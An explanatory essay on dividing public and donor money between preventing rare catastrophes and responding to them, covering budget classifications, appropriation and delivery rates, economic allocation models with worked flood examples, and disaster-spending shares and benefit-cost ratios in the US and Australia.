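# Preventive and Reactive Spending on Rare Catastrophic Risks, and Whether Preventive Mandates Are Delivered

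## Prevention, response and how public money reaches each

Governments, charitable donors and companies have to divide limited money between preventing rare disasters and responding to them. Preventive spending comes before a disaster and is meant to make it less likely or less damaging. Reactive spending pays for emergency response, relief and rebuilding once a disaster has begun. Researchers have studied the balance between the two for floods, wildfires and pandemics, and more recently for asteroid strikes, advanced AI and other dangers that could kill very large numbers of people. Whether the preventive money that governments promise leads to finished work is a separate question.

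Suppose a town lies on a river that floods badly about once in a hundred years. The council can build a levee to keep high water out of the streets, help owners raise their houses so that a flood does less damage, or buy boats, train crews and stockpile food and blankets. Or it can do none of this and pay for rescue, shelter and rebuilding if a flood comes.

The levee and the raised houses are what US disaster law calls mitigation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for disaster planning describes this as "any sustained action" that reduces or eliminates the long-term risk to life and property from hazards. (In climate policy, mitigation means cutting emissions.) The boats, crews and warehouse are response capacity, the ability to act once a disaster begins. The town must buy much of it in advance because there is no time to train crews once a flood starts. US emergency managers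 distinguish between the two. According to the State of New Hampshire's *Hazard Mitigation* page, mitigation differs from preparing for an event or responding to one, and it reduces the need for response resources later.

### Two ways to draw the line

Public budgets mostly divide disaster spending by whether it comes before, during or after the disaster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Wildfire and the Budget in the 119th Congress* (2025), Congress funds land management and hazard mitigation before a wildfire, firefighting during it, and recovery afterward. Political scientists often divide spending the same way. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) counts mitigation and preparedness as prevention, and recovery and rebuilding as relief, so the town's levee and its warehouse of blankets would both count as prevention.

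Economic theory divides the same spending by its effect. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size or makes up for part of it. Self-insurance in this sense needs no insurance company. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries, using the example of an imaginary island where every flood does the same damage. Without dikes, the island floods every second year. Building dikes is self-protection. Dikes 6 feet high reduce flooding to one year in six, and dikes 15 feet high to one year in eleven. The islanders can also self-insure by storing food in dry years to eat in the flood year. To have 100 tonnes ready, they must save 100 tonnes in each dry year without dikes, 20 tonnes with the lower dikes and 10 with the higher ones.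 Dikes therefore reduce the food that must be saved each dry year, which complicates any rule for dividing a fixed budget between the two.

The stockpile belongs with the levee if we classify spending by timing, because the town pays for both before the flood, but with rescue and relief if we classify it by effect, because it does nothing to keep the water out. The classification of raised houses changes in the same way, so the legal category of mitigation contains both of Ehrlich and Becker's types.

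Fire crews are harder to classify, and published totals depend on where the analyst puts them. The US government has a budget line for wildfire "preparedness", which the Congressional Research Service describes as prevention, detection, equipment and training. It is separate from "suppression", the active fighting of fires. In the Department of the Interior (2025) budget, the preparedness line pays for firefighters, engines and other heavy equipment, which count as prevention under the definition that Gilens and his co-authors use. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, treats preparedness as response in *US Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (2026), and compares roughly $35 billion for suppression and preparedness over ten years with $7.7 billion for mitigation and risk reduction. Counting preparedness as prevention would narrow that gap, even though the spending itself would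 be the same.

The division by effect is also imprecise, because it depends on how the event is defined. The Interior Department wants its crews to achieve a high success rate in "initial attack", which means stopping fires while they are small. A crew that does this reduces the loss if the event is the first spark, but reduces the probability of the event if it is a fire that burns down a town. Even a levee lowers the probability of the event only if the event is a flooded street rather than a high river.

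In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg classify defences by the stage of a catastrophe at which they act. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes, response lowers the chance that it grows to a global scale, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. They acknowledge that the boundaries "aren't crisp" and that one activity may help at several stages. Response also includes work done in advance, such as measures to limit the damage from an asteroid impact, even if a government pays for them decades before any asteroid arrives.

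Preventive spending can also come during or after a disaster. In *Prevention*, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) gives dams and embankments as examples of prevention, but adds that people can also take preventive measures during or after an event, such as keeping floodwater from contaminating a town's water supply. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs one mitigation grant programme that opens only after the president has declared a major disaster. If a town uses such a grant to raise its houses after a flood, the spending is preventive because its purpose is to reduce losses in the next flood, even though the money became available only because of the last one.

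Dividing spending by time is the practical way to compare real budgets, because accounts record when money was spent and what it bought, but rarely how it affected risk. Response capacity should be listed separately where the figures allow, because some analysts count it as preventive and others as reactive.

### Why rare catastrophes differ from frequent losses

A town that floods every other spring can judge whether its levee is worth the money much sooner than a town that floods once a century. Experiments suggest that people who judge a rare loss by their own experience give it less weight than its odds deserve, whereas people who have only read the odds tend to give it more. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). One choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a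 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before choosing one for real money. The sure loss was the choice of 64% of the students who read the odds and 28% of those who sampled the outcomes.

Students in the button group made a median of only 15 presses across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would predict. A town council usually knows the odds because engineers supply them. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes a later experiment that is closer to the council's position. Participants knew from the start that they could take a sure loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Before they saw any results, they chose the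 sure loss 51% of the time. After seeing the results of a few rounds, they took the gamble 65% of the time, behaving as if they believed "it won't happen to me".

Erev explains the error with simple probability. If an event has probability *p* in each round, the chance that *k* rounds contain no such event is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a 1-in-20 event, that chance stays above one half until *k* reaches 14, so anyone who relies on 13 or fewer experiences will probably have seen nothing go wrong. By the same formula, if a flood has a 1% chance each year, most stretches of 68 years contain no flood, and a mayor who serves for eight years has about a 92% chance of never seeing one. The formula doesn't depend on the stakes, but the stakes in these experiments were tiny (a loss of 32 points cost a student 64 cents), so the results show the direction of the error and are weak evidence of its size in a public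 budget.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener builds a wider argument on the same lack of experience. Overfishing and similar problems of shared resources are hard, but societies can learn from repeated losses to act together. Wiener argues that rare catastrophes are a different kind of problem, in which people misperceive and mismanage the risk. Past records are a poor guide to the size of catastrophes as well as their frequency. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophes have fat tails, which means that the worst case can be far worse than anything on record. They think that in many cases governments should not try to eliminate such risks.

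Even successful prevention leaves little to see. A levee looks like waste if the river stays low for thirty years, and if the river rises and the levee holds, residents see only a dry street. UNDRR's *Financing prevention and de-risking investment* argues that politicians wrongly regard resilience as a risky cost "for an event that might never happen within a political term". The results of rescue are easier to see because the people it saves can be counted.

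The last difference is that some catastrophes allow no recovery. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, adds a term to the usual economic model of welfare over time. The term equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Consumption falls and then recovers after an ordinary disaster, but extinction sets the term to 0 permanently, which removes all later welfare. Most floods and fires are ordinary disasters in this sense, although the deaths they cause are permanent. Nobody can rebuild after extinction, so the whole budget for that risk has to go on preventing the catastrophe, stopping it early or making sure that somebody survives.

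### From a stated target to reduced risk

Suppose the US government announces a plan to elevate 1,000 houses along a river within five years, at a cost of $200 million. The announcement sets a target but provides no money. Congress must first pass an appropriation, which is the legislature's permission to spend. Saturno's *Introduction to Budget Authority* (2022) explains that an appropriation lets an agency enter into commitments that the Treasury will later pay, but doesn't set cash aside. If Congress appropriates $160 million, the plan is a fifth short of the money it needs before work begins.

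Congress can provide the money in its regular annual bills or in a supplemental appropriation, which adds funds outside that cycle. Supplementals usually meet urgent and unforeseen needs such as natural disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process*, so they are a common route for reactive spending but not a reliable sign of it. For example, the 2021 infrastructure law gave the wildfire agencies "emergency" supplemental money, some of which they could spend on clearing flammable vegetation, a preventive measure.

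The executive branch can also hold up money that an agency has permission to spend. The White House budget office releases the money in portions, by quarter or by project, and the agency may not commit more than its portion. GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005), from Congress's auditors, describes how officials can hold some of the money in reserve. Officials who do this must propose either a deferral, which delays the spending, or a rescission, which cancels it.

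In FEMA's main post-disaster mitigation programme, a state or tribal government applies to the agency for a grant and may pass the money on to towns. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for that programme defines a grant award as the federal and non-federal contributions together. A town that cannot raise its own share may therefore lose the project. The definition also means that the sum of awards is larger than the federal money in them.

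An obligation is an agency's binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract or a purchase order. Saturno distinguishes money that an agency must obligate within one fiscal year, money with a longer fixed period and money that remains available until the agency has spent it. One-year money expires if the agency has not obligated it by the end of the year, so a project can lose its funding because of a slow review even when nobody opposes it. The outlay, which is the payment itself, may follow years later. Low outlays early in a programme can mean failure or just the ordinary delay between signing a contract and paying the builder.

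After the government funds preventive work such as raising a house, somebody still has to design the work, get it through environmental review and find a contractor. For hazardous fuel treatment, which means thinning, clearing or deliberately burning vegetation to make later wildfires less severe, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that federal land agencies generally lead the planning and environmental compliance, while contractors or state partners do the work on the ground. A delay at either stage leaves money committed but the forest untreated. Counting the finished work is also difficult because US law has no standard definition of "hazardous fuels", so the number of treated acres depends on what the agency chooses to include.

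The final step, from a completed project to reduced risk, is the hardest to check. In a programme to raise houses above flood level, contractors may raise the houses that were least likely to flood. Builders may also put up 300 new houses at ground level on the same riverbank, so the town's potential flood losses increase even though the programme meets its target.

The delivery rate is the share of a stated preventive target, in money or in work, completed by a given date. Suppose that after five years the agency has obligated $120 million of the $200 million for the river plan and paid out $90 million, and that 350 houses stand on new foundations. The delivery rate is 45% measured by payments and 35% measured by houses. An official could truthfully report that Congress had provided 80% of the money even with 650 families still living at the old level. Pledges from donors and companies need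 no appropriation, but they also must be budgeted, committed and paid before there is any work to inspect.

There are two main questions about this spending. The first is whether moving money from response to prevention, or back, would reduce expected losses. Gilens and his co-authors cite figures that put US government spending on relief at two to fifteen times its spending on prevention. That ratio alone does not prove that the split is wrong, since some disasters are cheap to repair and very expensive to prevent. The second question is whether the preventive work gets done. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors treat designing a good policy as only one step towards prevention, because governments must then carry it out and may delegate that work to others. If a government budgeted for the ideal split but completed a third of its preventive work, the actual split would differ from the budgeted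 one.

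## How a fixed budget should be divided

How much of a fixed budget should go to prevention depends on what the next dollar would buy if spent on prevention or on disaster response. Economists have studied the question since the 1970s, first for households choosing how to protect themselves and later for governments facing several catastrophes at once. Most of their models start from expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do.

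### Self-protection, self-insurance and market insurance

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) examines how people should combine self-protection and self-insurance with market insurance, where they pay a company a premium and it compensates them after a loss.

Self-insurance and market insurance are substitutes because they work in nearly the same way. Both cost money whatever happens and pay off only if the loss occurs. Courbage, Rey and Treich explain in *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of later research, that when insurance becomes more expensive and the risk stays the same, people buy less of it and self-insure more.

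Suppose a homeowner can rent pumps that would limit flood damage, and the house has a 1-in-100 chance of flooding during the rental. An owner who cares only about the average cost should keep adding pumps until the last dollar spent would prevent just $100 of damage in a flood, because 99 times out of 100 it prevents nothing. A risk-averse owner, who dislikes large losses more than in proportion to their size, would rent somewhat more pumps.

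Insurance can encourage or discourage self-protection, depending on whether the premium reflects it. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage and has a 2% chance of occurring this year, so a fair premium is $2,000. The owner installs a barrier that halves the chance. If the insurer sees the barrier and cuts the premium to $1,000, the owner keeps the whole benefit. Insurance may even encourage the purchase, because an uninsured owner who buys a barrier and is flooded anyway loses the price of the barrier on top of the damage. If the insurer charges every house on the street the same premium, the owner saves nothing by installing one. Ehrlich and Becker, in a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, expected insurance to discourage self-protection in that case. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Ehrlich and Yin (2012),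 in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, think insurers are unlikely to reward individual care in typical American health policies, because premiums there reflect the average risk of a pool of customers.

A town can insure its buildings, but no outside insurer could compensate the whole world for a global catastrophe. The remaining options are to make such a catastrophe less likely or to reduce the damage it would do.

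### The rule for the last dollar

Suppose the council in the river town has a budget *B*. It spends *x* on the levee, which lowers the probability of a flood, *p*(*x*). It spends *y* on response capacity such as boats and crews, which lowers the loss if a flood comes, *L*(*y*). The council wants to minimise expected loss, *p*(*x*) × *L*(*y*), with *x* + *y* = *B*.

If the council moves one dollar from the crews to the levee, the probability falls by −*p*′(*x*), which reduces expected loss by −*p*′(*x*) × *L*(*y*). The damage in a flood rises by −*L*′(*y*), which increases expected loss by −*L*′(*y*) × *p*(*x*). As long as one of these amounts is larger than the other, the council can gain by moving money. At the best split between the two they are equal, and dividing both by *p*(*x*) × *L*(*y*) gives:

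−*p*′(*x*) / *p*(*x*) = −*L*′(*y*) / *L*(*y*)

The left side is the fraction by which the last dollar spent on the levee cuts the remaining probability of a flood. The right side is the fraction by which the last dollar spent on the crews cuts the remaining damage. The best split makes these fractions equal. The original probability and damage cancel out. Cutting the chance of a flood by 1% is worth as much as cutting its damage by 1%, whether the flood comes every ten years or every ten thousand. In this model, rarity affects how much is worth spending in total but has no direct effect on how to split it.

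Dividing the budget beats spending it all on one measure only if proportional returns diminish, so that each further unit of money cuts a smaller fraction of what remains than the one before. Suppose instead that the flood probability *p* and the damage *L* both decline exponentially, with *p* proportional to e^(−*x*/20) and *L* proportional to e^(−*y*/60). Each extra unit then cuts the remaining probability by about 5% or the remaining damage by about 1.7%, however much the council has already spent, so all the money should go to the levee. If the two rates were equal, every split would do equally well.

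Real lists of projects tend to behave this way. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) models the choice among 52 projects for the state of Iowa. Each project multiplies the probability of a hazard, or one of six kinds of damage from it, by a fixed fraction, and the model searches for the set of projects within the budget that leaves the lowest expected damage. The fractions are constant, as in the exponential case, but the state can carry out each project only once, so after it funds the projects that cut risk most per dollar, the remaining ones cut it less.

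Their data also show that a rare event can add substantially to expected losses. In Iowa, a severe earthquake has a 0.75% chance of occurring each year and would cause $18.35 billion in property damage, an expected loss of about $138 million a year. Floods occur almost every second year and cause an average of about $81 million a year in property damage, plus crop losses.

Other projects have increasing returns. Half a levee keeps out very little water, and most of the benefit comes from completing the last section. Where proportional returns increase on both sides, the split that satisfies the equation is the worst possible one, and the council should finish one project or the other.

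### Risk aversion, targets and the relief bill

Minimising expected loss treats a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad, but a risk-averse council would consider the second worse. Ehrlich and Yin show that, for such a council, the last dollar spent on self-protection must reduce the probability of a loss by a larger proportion than the last dollar spent on self-insurance reduces its size. When both would raise average income by the same amount, self-insurance does more to narrow the gap between good and bad years, so self-protection has to raise average income by more to be equally worthwhile.

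Risk aversion doesn't necessarily reduce total prevention. Courbage and colleagues report that it always raises spending on self-insurance in the basic model, and tends to raise self-protection too when the probability of loss is close to zero. It can reduce self-protection when a loss is likely, because the money spent makes the worst outcome slightly worse.

An official target can distort the split more seriously than either preference. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, compares two measures of risk for a loss that either happens in full or not at all. One is Value-at-Risk at the 99% level, the smallest amount that losses have no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. Suppose a town with a 2% chance of flooding tries to minimise this figure plus the cost of its defences. Chong shows that it should either reduce the flood probability to exactly 1% and stop, or leave the probability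 alone and reduce the damage, but never do both. At exactly 1% the measure is zero, however many people the flood would kill, so a town that started with a 1% chance would do nothing.

Tail Value-at-Risk averages losses over the worst 1% of cases instead. For a flood with a probability of 1% or less, this average equals 100 times *p* × *L*, so the town again minimises probability times damage, and a mixture can be best. This measure is much better for rare catastrophes because Value-at-Risk can ignore them completely.

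Chong also allows the cost of one activity to depend on the other. Flood barriers and indoor renovations may compete for the same contractors, which makes each more expensive when the town does both. If a single retrofit covers both, they may instead share design and engineering costs, which favours doing them together.

The fixed budget is a simplification, because the council pays for boats and crews in advance but most of the cost of rescue and rebuilding arises only if the flood comes. If the government can raise that money when it needs it, the sum to minimise becomes *x* + *p*(*x*) × [*y* + *L*(*y*)], where *y* is now reactive spending. This sum is lowest when the last dollar of relief saves one dollar of damage and the last dollar spent on the levee saves one dollar of expected damage and relief combined. A government that leaves the cost of relief out of this calculation will spend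 too little on the levee.

### A worked example and the effect of delivery

As an illustration, suppose the council has a budget of 100 units and both kinds of spending have diminishing proportional returns. Spending *x* on the levee divides the flood probability by 1 + *x*/20, and spending *y* on response capacity divides the damage by 1 + *y*/60. The last unit spent on the levee cuts the probability by a fraction 1/(20 + *x*), and the last unit spent on response cuts the damage by a fraction 1/(60 + *y*). The best split makes these fractions equal, which happens when *x* is 40 more than *y*, so 70 units go to the levee and 30 to response. This divides the probability by 4.5 and the damage by 1.5, leaving 14.8% of the original expected loss. Spending 5 on the levee and 95 on response would leave 31.0%, more than twice as much.

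These figures assume that all the money for the levee pays for effective work. Suppose instead that only 20% does and the rest buys nothing, while response money is still fully effective. Spending *x* on the levee then divides the probability by only 1 + *x*/100. The best split reverses to 30 for the levee and 70 for response, which leaves 35.5% of the original expected loss. Keeping 70 for the levee and 30 for response would leave 39.2%.

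| Split (levee to response) | All levee money delivered | 40% delivered | 20% delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 14.8% | 27.8% | 39.2% |
| 30 to 70 | 18.5% | 28.8% | 35.5% |
| 5 to 95 | 31.0% | 35.2% | 36.9% |

*Share of the original expected loss that remains in the illustrative example.*

The right split therefore depends on the delivery rate. In this example, 5 to 95 is a very poor choice with full delivery, but it beats 70 to 30 when delivery is 20%. Once the levee's delivery rate falls to 12.5%, the best split gives it no money. Low spending on prevention alone therefore doesn't show whether a government is neglecting a good investment or reacting sensibly to a programme that seldom finishes anything.

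Improving delivery can still do much more than moving money. At a 20% delivery rate, moving 40 of the 100 units from the levee to response reduces the remaining loss from 39.2% to 35.5%. The council could get the same result by raising the delivery rate to about 25% without moving any money. Doubling the rate to 40% and adjusting the split would reduce the remaining loss to 27.2%. Better delivery also costs money, such as for engineers or permit reviewers, but the council could spend up to 26 of its 100 units on doubling the rate and still do no worse than by moving money alone.

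The form of the shortfall also matters. A 20% delivery rate could mean that every project shrinks to a fifth of its planned size, as in the table, or that the levee has a 1-in-5 chance of being completed and gives no protection otherwise. The second case is worse because the first few units of work do the most good, and the council usually gets none of them. A split of 70 to 30 would then leave 56.3% of the expected loss, and the best split would be about 5 to 95. Late delivery is less serious than either case. If the agency keeps the unspent money and finishes the levee three years behind schedule, the town loses only three years of protection.

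These results depend on the curves, and particularly on the assumption that only preventive spending is partly ineffective. If only 20% of the response money were effective too, the best choice would be to spend the whole budget on the levee, because the council would have only 20 units of effective money, and in this example the first 40 should go to the levee. To divide a real budget, officials would need to know how much an additional dollar would achieve in prevention and in response, which is harder to measure than the average return on past projects.

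### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same multiplication to human extinction. They write its probability as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c*, *g* and *e* are the chances that a threat gets past prevention, then response, then resilience.

If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, to take illustrative values, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves that chance. Taking one percentage point off *c* cuts it by a tenth, off *g* by a twentieth and off *e* by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise comparing how many times a given sum could halve each probability, which is the rule of equal proportional reductions with a third term.

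They conclude that all three layers usually deserve substantial funding if the budget is fairly large, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out and the next dollar then does as much good in another. The river town, for example, should build only the levee if it has 40 units or fewer, but should spend 30 on response if it has 100 and 80 if it has 200. Their advice is therefore weaker for a threat that receives very little money, where it may be right to fund only the best available measure.

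The conclusion also depends on counting only extinction. Most catastrophes would fall well short of that, and prevention avoids the harm from those too. Response does not help people harmed before it takes effect, and resilience, as they define it, matters only after a catastrophe has become global. If smaller catastrophes are counted, prevention should receive a larger share than the extinction formula suggests.

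How much larger depends on the value placed on avoiding extinction. With the same three probabilities, if a contained catastrophe kills 10 million people, a global one 2 billion and extinction all 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is 46.8 million. Halving *c* cuts this by 50% and halving *g* by 49%, but halving *e* cuts it by only 6%. If just 1 in 100 catastrophes became global, halving *g* would cut expected deaths by 35%. If only present deaths count, the objection is very strong against resilience and moderate against response. It is much weaker for anyone who thinks that losing all future generations would be thousands of times worse than the deaths themselves, because extinction then accounts for most of the expected loss and the three halvings again reduce it by nearly the same amount.

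Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the disease's spread but also delay research on a treatment. They also consider one threat at a time and do not divide money between asteroids, pandemics and wars.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that divides each budget correctly still has to decide how large each one should be. The usual advice is to pay for any project whose benefit exceeds its cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this rule can fail when the projects are large enough to change how rich a society is.

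In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so both together would leave a quarter of it. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption now and at the future date. It would give up as much as 40% to avert one, so either project is worthwhile by itself. Yet society should avert only one. On a welfare scale where numbers nearer zero are better, doing nothing scores −5, averting one catastrophe scores −4.62 and averting both scores −4.73. The first project leaves society poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. Society would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the second catastrophe, which is less than the 35% required.

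The presence of another catastrophe can also make prevention more valuable. People would give up 33% of consumption to avert one of the two catastrophes if it were the only threat, but 40% if they faced both. With both threats, they would expect a poorer future, so each unit of consumption saved for it would be worth more. A study of climate change or pandemics alone would miss both effects.

In the full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can happen repeatedly. Martin and Pindyck summarise the result as "benefits add but costs multiply", with both measured in terms of welfare. In one example, society faces many small, identical and independent catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Under their model society should avert only 17 of them, or 6 if people are much more risk-averse, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour averting them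 all. Starting with the most attractive project can also be a mistake. In another example, society should avert the second and third catastrophes and leave the first, even though the first would be the right choice if it could avert only one.

The usual cost-benefit test works for small projects, such as a town's levee, whose costs are tiny compared with the national economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. The finding that large projects must be judged together also depends on treating the cost of prevention as a permanent cut in the level of consumption. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that if both costs and benefits changed the rate of economic growth instead, each project could again be judged separately, but they consider that description of costs much less reasonable.

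Their argument is therefore a weak justification for low spending on prevention today, unless averting every serious threat would take a noticeable share of national income. It does mean a government cannot set the budget for one global catastrophe without knowing about the others. The size of the total budget also affects how it should be divided, since a small budget may justify only one kind of defence.

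### When no response is possible

If nothing the council buys for response can reduce the damage, the proportional return on *y* is zero, and the whole budget should go to prevention as long as prevention achieves anything. This situation is less common than it sounds. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think that little could stop a large asteroid impact from becoming a global catastrophe, so they would spend nothing on trying to. They would still divide the money between deflecting asteroids and securing food production, because stored food or new ways of growing it could keep people alive afterwards.

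In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve System economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study cyberattacks on financial firms that rely on AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as making trades. They divide a fixed budget between detecting harmful actions and making catastrophic ones impossible in advance, for example by withholding a payment permission, and find that all of it should go to prevention. Detection reduces reversible harm, but it cannot stop irreversible actions and makes matters worse by driving attackers towards them.

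Total risk in this part of their model is the sum of reversible and irreversible harm. As attackers become more capable, the irreversible part grows and money should move from detection to prevention. The whole budget should go to prevention once the attackers' capability reaches *b*e^(2*B*) / (2 + *δ*), where *b* is the reversible harm that would occur without any detection, *B* is the budget and *δ* measures how strongly detection diverts attackers. This threshold rises exponentially with the budget. If *b* and *δ* are both 1, it is about 2.5 for a budget of 1 and about 18 for a budget of 2. Against some attackers, a defender with a small budget should therefore spend it all on prevention, while one with a larger budget should still spend some on detection.

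Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an irreversible action takes effect before any monitor can react, so better monitoring does not change its probability. They describe their parameter values as illustrative. If a monitor could block even some of these actions in time, detection would be worth more and the threshold would be higher.

In the river example, a delivery rate of 20% was a reason to move money out of the levee. But if response achieves nothing, all 100 units should stay with the levee at any delivery rate above zero. The expected loss then falls to 16.7% of its original level if all the money turns into work, and to 50% if only a fifth of it does.

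## What is spent on each side and what prevention returns

Published accounts suggest that governments and donors put only a few per cent of their disaster money into prevention, while the best-known US study estimates that mitigation saves several dollars for each dollar it costs. Together these figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be that governments should spend far more on prevention, because the share depends heavily on what the accounts include and the estimated savings depend heavily on what the analysts assume.

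### How the money divides

The most complete international figures cover aid from richer countries to poorer ones. According to UNDRR's *International Cooperation in Disaster Risk Reduction*, donors gave $133 billion in disaster-related aid between 2010 and 2019. About $5.5 billion of this (4.1%) went to reducing risk before disasters, $119.8 billion (90.1%) to emergency response, and $7.7 billion (5.8%) to reconstruction, relief and rehabilitation. Aid of all kinds totaled $1.17 trillion over the same years, so risk reduction received about 0.5% of all aid. UNDRR's 2021 press release about these figures, *COVID-19 and extreme weather highlight folly of low investment in disaster prevention*, mistakenly gave 0.5% as the share of disaster-related aid, instead of 4.1%.

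UNDRR reports that as little as 2% of total aid from 2019 to 2023 went primarily to risk reduction. Less than 3% of humanitarian aid paid for prevention and preparedness, and 97% paid for response, relief and rebuilding. The apparent rise from 0.5% to 2% of total aid may come from a change in counting. Alliance2015 (2025), a network of European aid organisations, describes the 2% as the share of aid projects that listed risk reduction as an objective, which could differ greatly from the share of money. Humanitarian aid also feeds and shelters people fleeing wars, which disaster prevention could not have stopped, so its preventive share would be low even if donors spent generously on preventing disasters.

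There is less evidence about domestic budgets. UNDRR reports that in "certain countries" the money earmarked primarily for risk prevention averages less than 1% of the national budget. This is a share of all public spending, so it doesn't measure how spending on prevention compares with spending on relief. For example, a country below 1% could still split its spending evenly, with 0.5% of its budget going to each.

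Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, found in *Natural Disaster Funding Arrangements* (2014) that federal mitigation spending in recent years was only 3% of federal spending after disasters. Between 2009-10 and 2012-13, the federal government paid about A$7.0 billion through its two main recovery programmes and about A$115 million through its main mitigation agreement with the states. The Commission recommended raising federal mitigation funding to A$200 million a year, with the states matching it. Karen Chester, one of the commissioners, wanted 20–25% of federal disaster money to go to mitigation, according to the Australian Coastal Councils Association's *Inquiry recommends cuts to disaster recovery funding*.

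The federal government has since reached the recommended sum, at least before inflation. Its Disaster Ready Fund provides up to A$1 billion over the five years from July 2023, or A$200 million a year. But recovery costs have grown too. The National Emergency Management Agency's *Disaster Management Reform Discussion Paper* (2026) puts the recovery costs covered by federal-state funding arrangements at about A$35.9 billion between 2018-19 and 2024-25, or A$5.1 billion a year. The fund is about 4% of combined annual spending on the fund and recovery. The Centre for Policy Development's *Budgeting for Natural Disasters* estimates that the federal government alone spends about A$1.6 billion a year on recovery. With that figure, the fund's share would be 11%.

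Prevention's share of spending also depends on which years are counted. The Productivity Commission counted A$0.9 billion in federal post-disaster spending for the seven years to 2009, and A$13.0 billion, partly forecast, for the seven years to 2016. If the government had spent A$40 million a year on mitigation in both periods, prevention's share would have been 24% in the first and 2% in the second.

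### What the shares leave out

The cost of building codes barely appears in public accounts because builders and their customers pay it. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates that US code improvements since 1990 add about $1.2 billion a year to the cost of new buildings. Federally funded mitigation grants have cost about the same per year, totaling $27 billion over 23 years. Counting only the grants would miss about half of this preventive spending.

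Spending on protection is also hard to identify when it is part of ordinary infrastructure. When a council replaces a drain under a road with a wider one, its accounts usually record a road project. The Productivity Commission noted that state and local governments include mitigation in such work, but had no total for it. Private spending is missing too, although UNDRR's *International Day for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025) attributes about 75% of investment to the private sector. Official development assistance figures include grants and cheap loans but not loans near market rates, which a middle-income country might use to build a flood barrier.

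Some spending recorded as recovery pays for prevention. Colvin (2024), in *Independent Review of Commonwealth Disaster Funding*, found that Australian states had used recovery money to buy flood-prone homes, raise houses and rebuild infrastructure to a higher standard. He still concluded that the "overwhelming majority" of federal disaster spending went to recovery. He warned that his data, which covered A$15.9 billion of programmes over five years, might be incomplete because at least 19 departments and agencies managed more than 164 sources of disaster-related funding.

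Figures for reactive spending are also incomplete. NEMA reports a projection of about A$70 billion in recovery costs for the decade from July 2028, but this excludes emergency services, health care and relief payments to individuals. Including the missing spending on both sides could raise or lower the preventive share.

Even with an accurate share, an analyst could not conclude that too little is spent on prevention without also knowing what more prevention would achieve. The same is true of the US ratio of relief to prevention.

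### How analysts build a benefit-cost ratio

A benefit-cost ratio divides the losses a project is expected to avoid by what the project costs. The most widely quoted US ratios come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019). Its earlier editions received funding from federal agencies, the organisation that publishes the main US model building codes, and an insurance institute whose construction standard the study evaluates. Some of these funders had an interest in favourable results, which is a reason to check the study's assumptions but not to dismiss its findings.

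To calculate a ratio, an analyst first lists the possible disasters and estimates the yearly probability of each. The next step is to estimate the damage with and without the project. Multiplying each probability by the damage avoided, and adding the results, gives the average loss avoided per year, *A*. If the project costs *C* and lasts *T* years, the ratio is:

(1/*C*) × Σ *A* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, summed over years *t* = 1 to *T*

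The discount rate, *r*, reduces the value of savings that arrive later.

Suppose raising a house costs $60,000. Each year there is a 4% chance of a moderate flood, in which the higher floor would prevent $50,000 of damage, and a 1% chance of a severe one, in which it would prevent $150,000. The average loss avoided is $2,000 + $1,500, or $3,500 a year. Over 75 years, the savings total more than four times the cost. With a discount rate of 2%, they are worth about $135,000 today, or 2.3 times the cost. With a rate of 7%, they are worth about $50,000, or 0.8 times the cost, so the project fails a benefit-cost test.

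The choice of discount rate affects the published benefit-cost ratios. The institute's fact sheet on federal grants, *Mitigation Saves* (2019), uses a rate based on the cost of borrowing. It describes 7% as the White House budget office's rate and lists whether that rate makes "economic and ethical sense" among its open questions. A low rate is easier to defend when a project protects people decades from now, but a government that could earn more from other investments has a reason to use a higher one.

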